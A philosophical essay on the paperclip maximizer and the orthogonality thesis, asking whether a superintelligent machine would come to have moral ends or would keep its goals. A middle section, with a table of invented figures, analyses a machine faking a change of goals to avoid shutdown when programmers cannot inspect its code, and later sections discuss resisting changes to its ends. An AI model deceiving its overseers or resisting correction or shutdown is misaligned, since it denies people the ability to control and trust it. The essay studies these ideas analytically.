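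Petersen's solution is that an agent can judge its ends by their coherence, which is too formal to be an end itself. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, he may be making his beliefs and wishes fit together better, and so working out what he really wants. A maximizer that wasn't sure whether useless paperclips counted could reason the same way. It would expect its future copies to carry on its project, and would see that it was itself carrying on a project of its engineers. Because software can split and copy itself, it would find no sharp line between its own aims and theirs, or between theirs and everyone else's. It would end up seeking a coherent set of aims that took everyone's into account, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

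It isn't clear why the machine would go beyond its engineers' instructions. A lawyer may read a dead woman's letters to find out what she meant by a clause in her will, and this doesn't make him share her other aims. A maximizer could likewise study its engineers to learn what they meant by "paperclip" without adopting their other aims.

Petersen also admits that his argument doesn't apply to a machine with a simple, precise end, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. We assumed at the outset that the paperclip maximizer's end is definite, so his argument may not apply to it. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%.

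### Knowing without caring

Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they morally ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If objective moral truths exist, and a superintelligent machine would learn them, internalism seems to imply that the machine would be motivated to act on them. Häggström uses the term "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of views needed to force the machine to behave morally.

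The individual views are fairly popular. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards the opposite view.

Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even from a strong form of internalism. He considers amoralists, people who understand ethics very well but don't care about it, such as a professor who gives excellent moral advice and never feels inclined to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say that when he calls an act wrong, he isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, and perhaps means only that other people call it wrong.

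They could say the same about a machine that writes the best book ever written on the ethics of killing and then turns its readers into paperclips. By their theory, the machine never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but it would still have killed its readers.

The same reply works for judgments about rationality. Suppose nobody can sincerely judge that they have most reason to stop doing something without being motivated to stop. Then a maximizer with no inclination to stop making paperclips hasn't judged that it has most reason to stop. But it may know exactly why Parfit would call its end irrational, and be able to predict what he would say about any other end.

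Someone who hopes that the machine will become moral should also avoid being too confident in a chain of controversial claims. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that there are objective moral truths. If there are, she thinks it 80% likely that a superintelligent machine would learn them, and if it did, 25% likely that they would motivate it to act differently. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 12%. Häggström similarly concludes that the possibility that the tall order holds makes disaster less likely but leaves some risk.

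A machine that learned the moral truth might not be safe for us either. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if only the total amount of pleasure mattered. A machine that learned this would have strong moral reasons to rearrange all matter, including our brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure.

### The maximizer considers a change

Suppose a maximizer expects to make 10 billion paperclips if it keeps its end. If it adopted the end of relieving suffering instead, it expects it would run hospitals and make only a million, to hold patients' notes together. It keeps its end because that yields more paperclips.

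Suppose the machine becomes 99% confident that Parfit is right and its end is irrational. If it keeps that end, it will make 10 billion paperclips whether he is right or not, so the expected number is 0.99 × 10 billion + 0.01 × 10 billion, which is still 10 billion. If it changes its end, the number is still a million. Believing Parfit therefore doesn't change the machine's choice, unless the belief motivates it in some way this calculation leaves out.

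But a maximizer might change its end for other reasons. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine one that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break its promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its end to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want.

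The table gives invented figures for such a case. If the programmers switch the machine off, it makes no paperclips.

| What the machine does | Chance that the programmers let it run | Paperclips if it runs | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its end | 20% | 10 billion | 2 billion |
| Adopts the mixed end, and the programmers can check | 95% | 4 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Adopts the mixed end, and the programmers can't check | 20% | 4 billion | 0.8 billion |
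| Keeps its end and successfully fakes the change | 95% | 10 billion | 9.5 billion |

If the programmers can read the machine's code, it can't fake the change, so its best option is to adopt the mixed end. If they can't, it gains nothing from a real change, and it will either fake one or openly keep its old end. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where a machine changes its end. The machine must expect the change to serve its old end better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its end at least partly.

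If the machine has really changed its end, it will still care about the programmers even if it later becomes too powerful for anyone to switch off. But its reason for changing wasn't that its old end was irrational. If the programmers had told it to care about staples instead, it might have agreed for the same reason.

Such changes can also leave a machine with an end it would never have chosen originally. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer, with both agreeing to value the two products equally. They then meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks would more than make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change made sense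 given the end it had at the time.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false if it means that any end can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that more or less any pairing of an end with a level of intelligence is possible in some environment or other. A maximizer far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its end.

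### Would it be irrational to give up the end?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that reason requires a machine to preserve its end. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this aim overnight. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, and she doesn't paint. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to an end she has at the time.

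A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answers that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps her aim. This seems right about Marian if she wants a blue wall regardless of how she may have changed by the time it is finished.

Southan and colleagues claim only that a machine that abandoned its ends wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, not that machines will abandon them. Even if they are right, a machine that ranks its options by the total number of paperclips will keep its end in most situations.

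Whether a machine would change its end depends more on how it ranks its options than on how intelligent it is. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves results about several kinds of agent that can rewrite their own ends. An agent that judges each possible future by the end it would have in that future will give itself an end that any outcome fully satisfies. An agent that ignores the effects of rewriting itself may or may not change its end. An agent that foresees these effects and judges them by its present end will resist the change. The paperclip maximizer is of this last kind, because it wants there to be more paperclips, not to be pleased with however many there are.

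### What the verdict predicts

We can expect many forms of structural irrationality to disappear as machines become more intelligent, although some may take more resources to repair than the repair is worth. The hurriedly trained machine that sabotages its own factory, for example, makes fewer paperclips than it could. If it is intelligent enough to notice the fault and able to repair it, it has a reason to do so.

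The complaint that paperclips aren't worth wanting is different, because agreeing with it wouldn't help the machine make more of them. The same is true of Smith's charge that the machine lacks desires that every fully rational agent would have. It would try to acquire those desires only if having them led to more paperclips.

People often respond when told they are being unreasonable, because many of us want good reasons for what we do and feel embarrassed when we can't find any. A man who had never thought about his indifference to Tuesdays might therefore start to care about them. But a coherent eccentric has already heard the objections and still has his end, so calling him irrational again is unlikely to change him. The same is true of the paperclip maximizer.

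Engineers might try to give a paperclip maximizer a second desire, to have only ends worth having. With two final ends, it would no longer be a paperclip maximizer, and a good argument against paperclips might change what it did. It would still have to recognize the argument as good, and its desire for worthwhile ends would have to outweigh its desire for paperclips.

Even if philosophers agreed that the paperclip maximizer is irrational, the manager of a hospital next to its factory wouldn't know whether to move her patients. It would help her more to know whether the machine has any goals besides making paperclips, and whether anyone can still switch it off.
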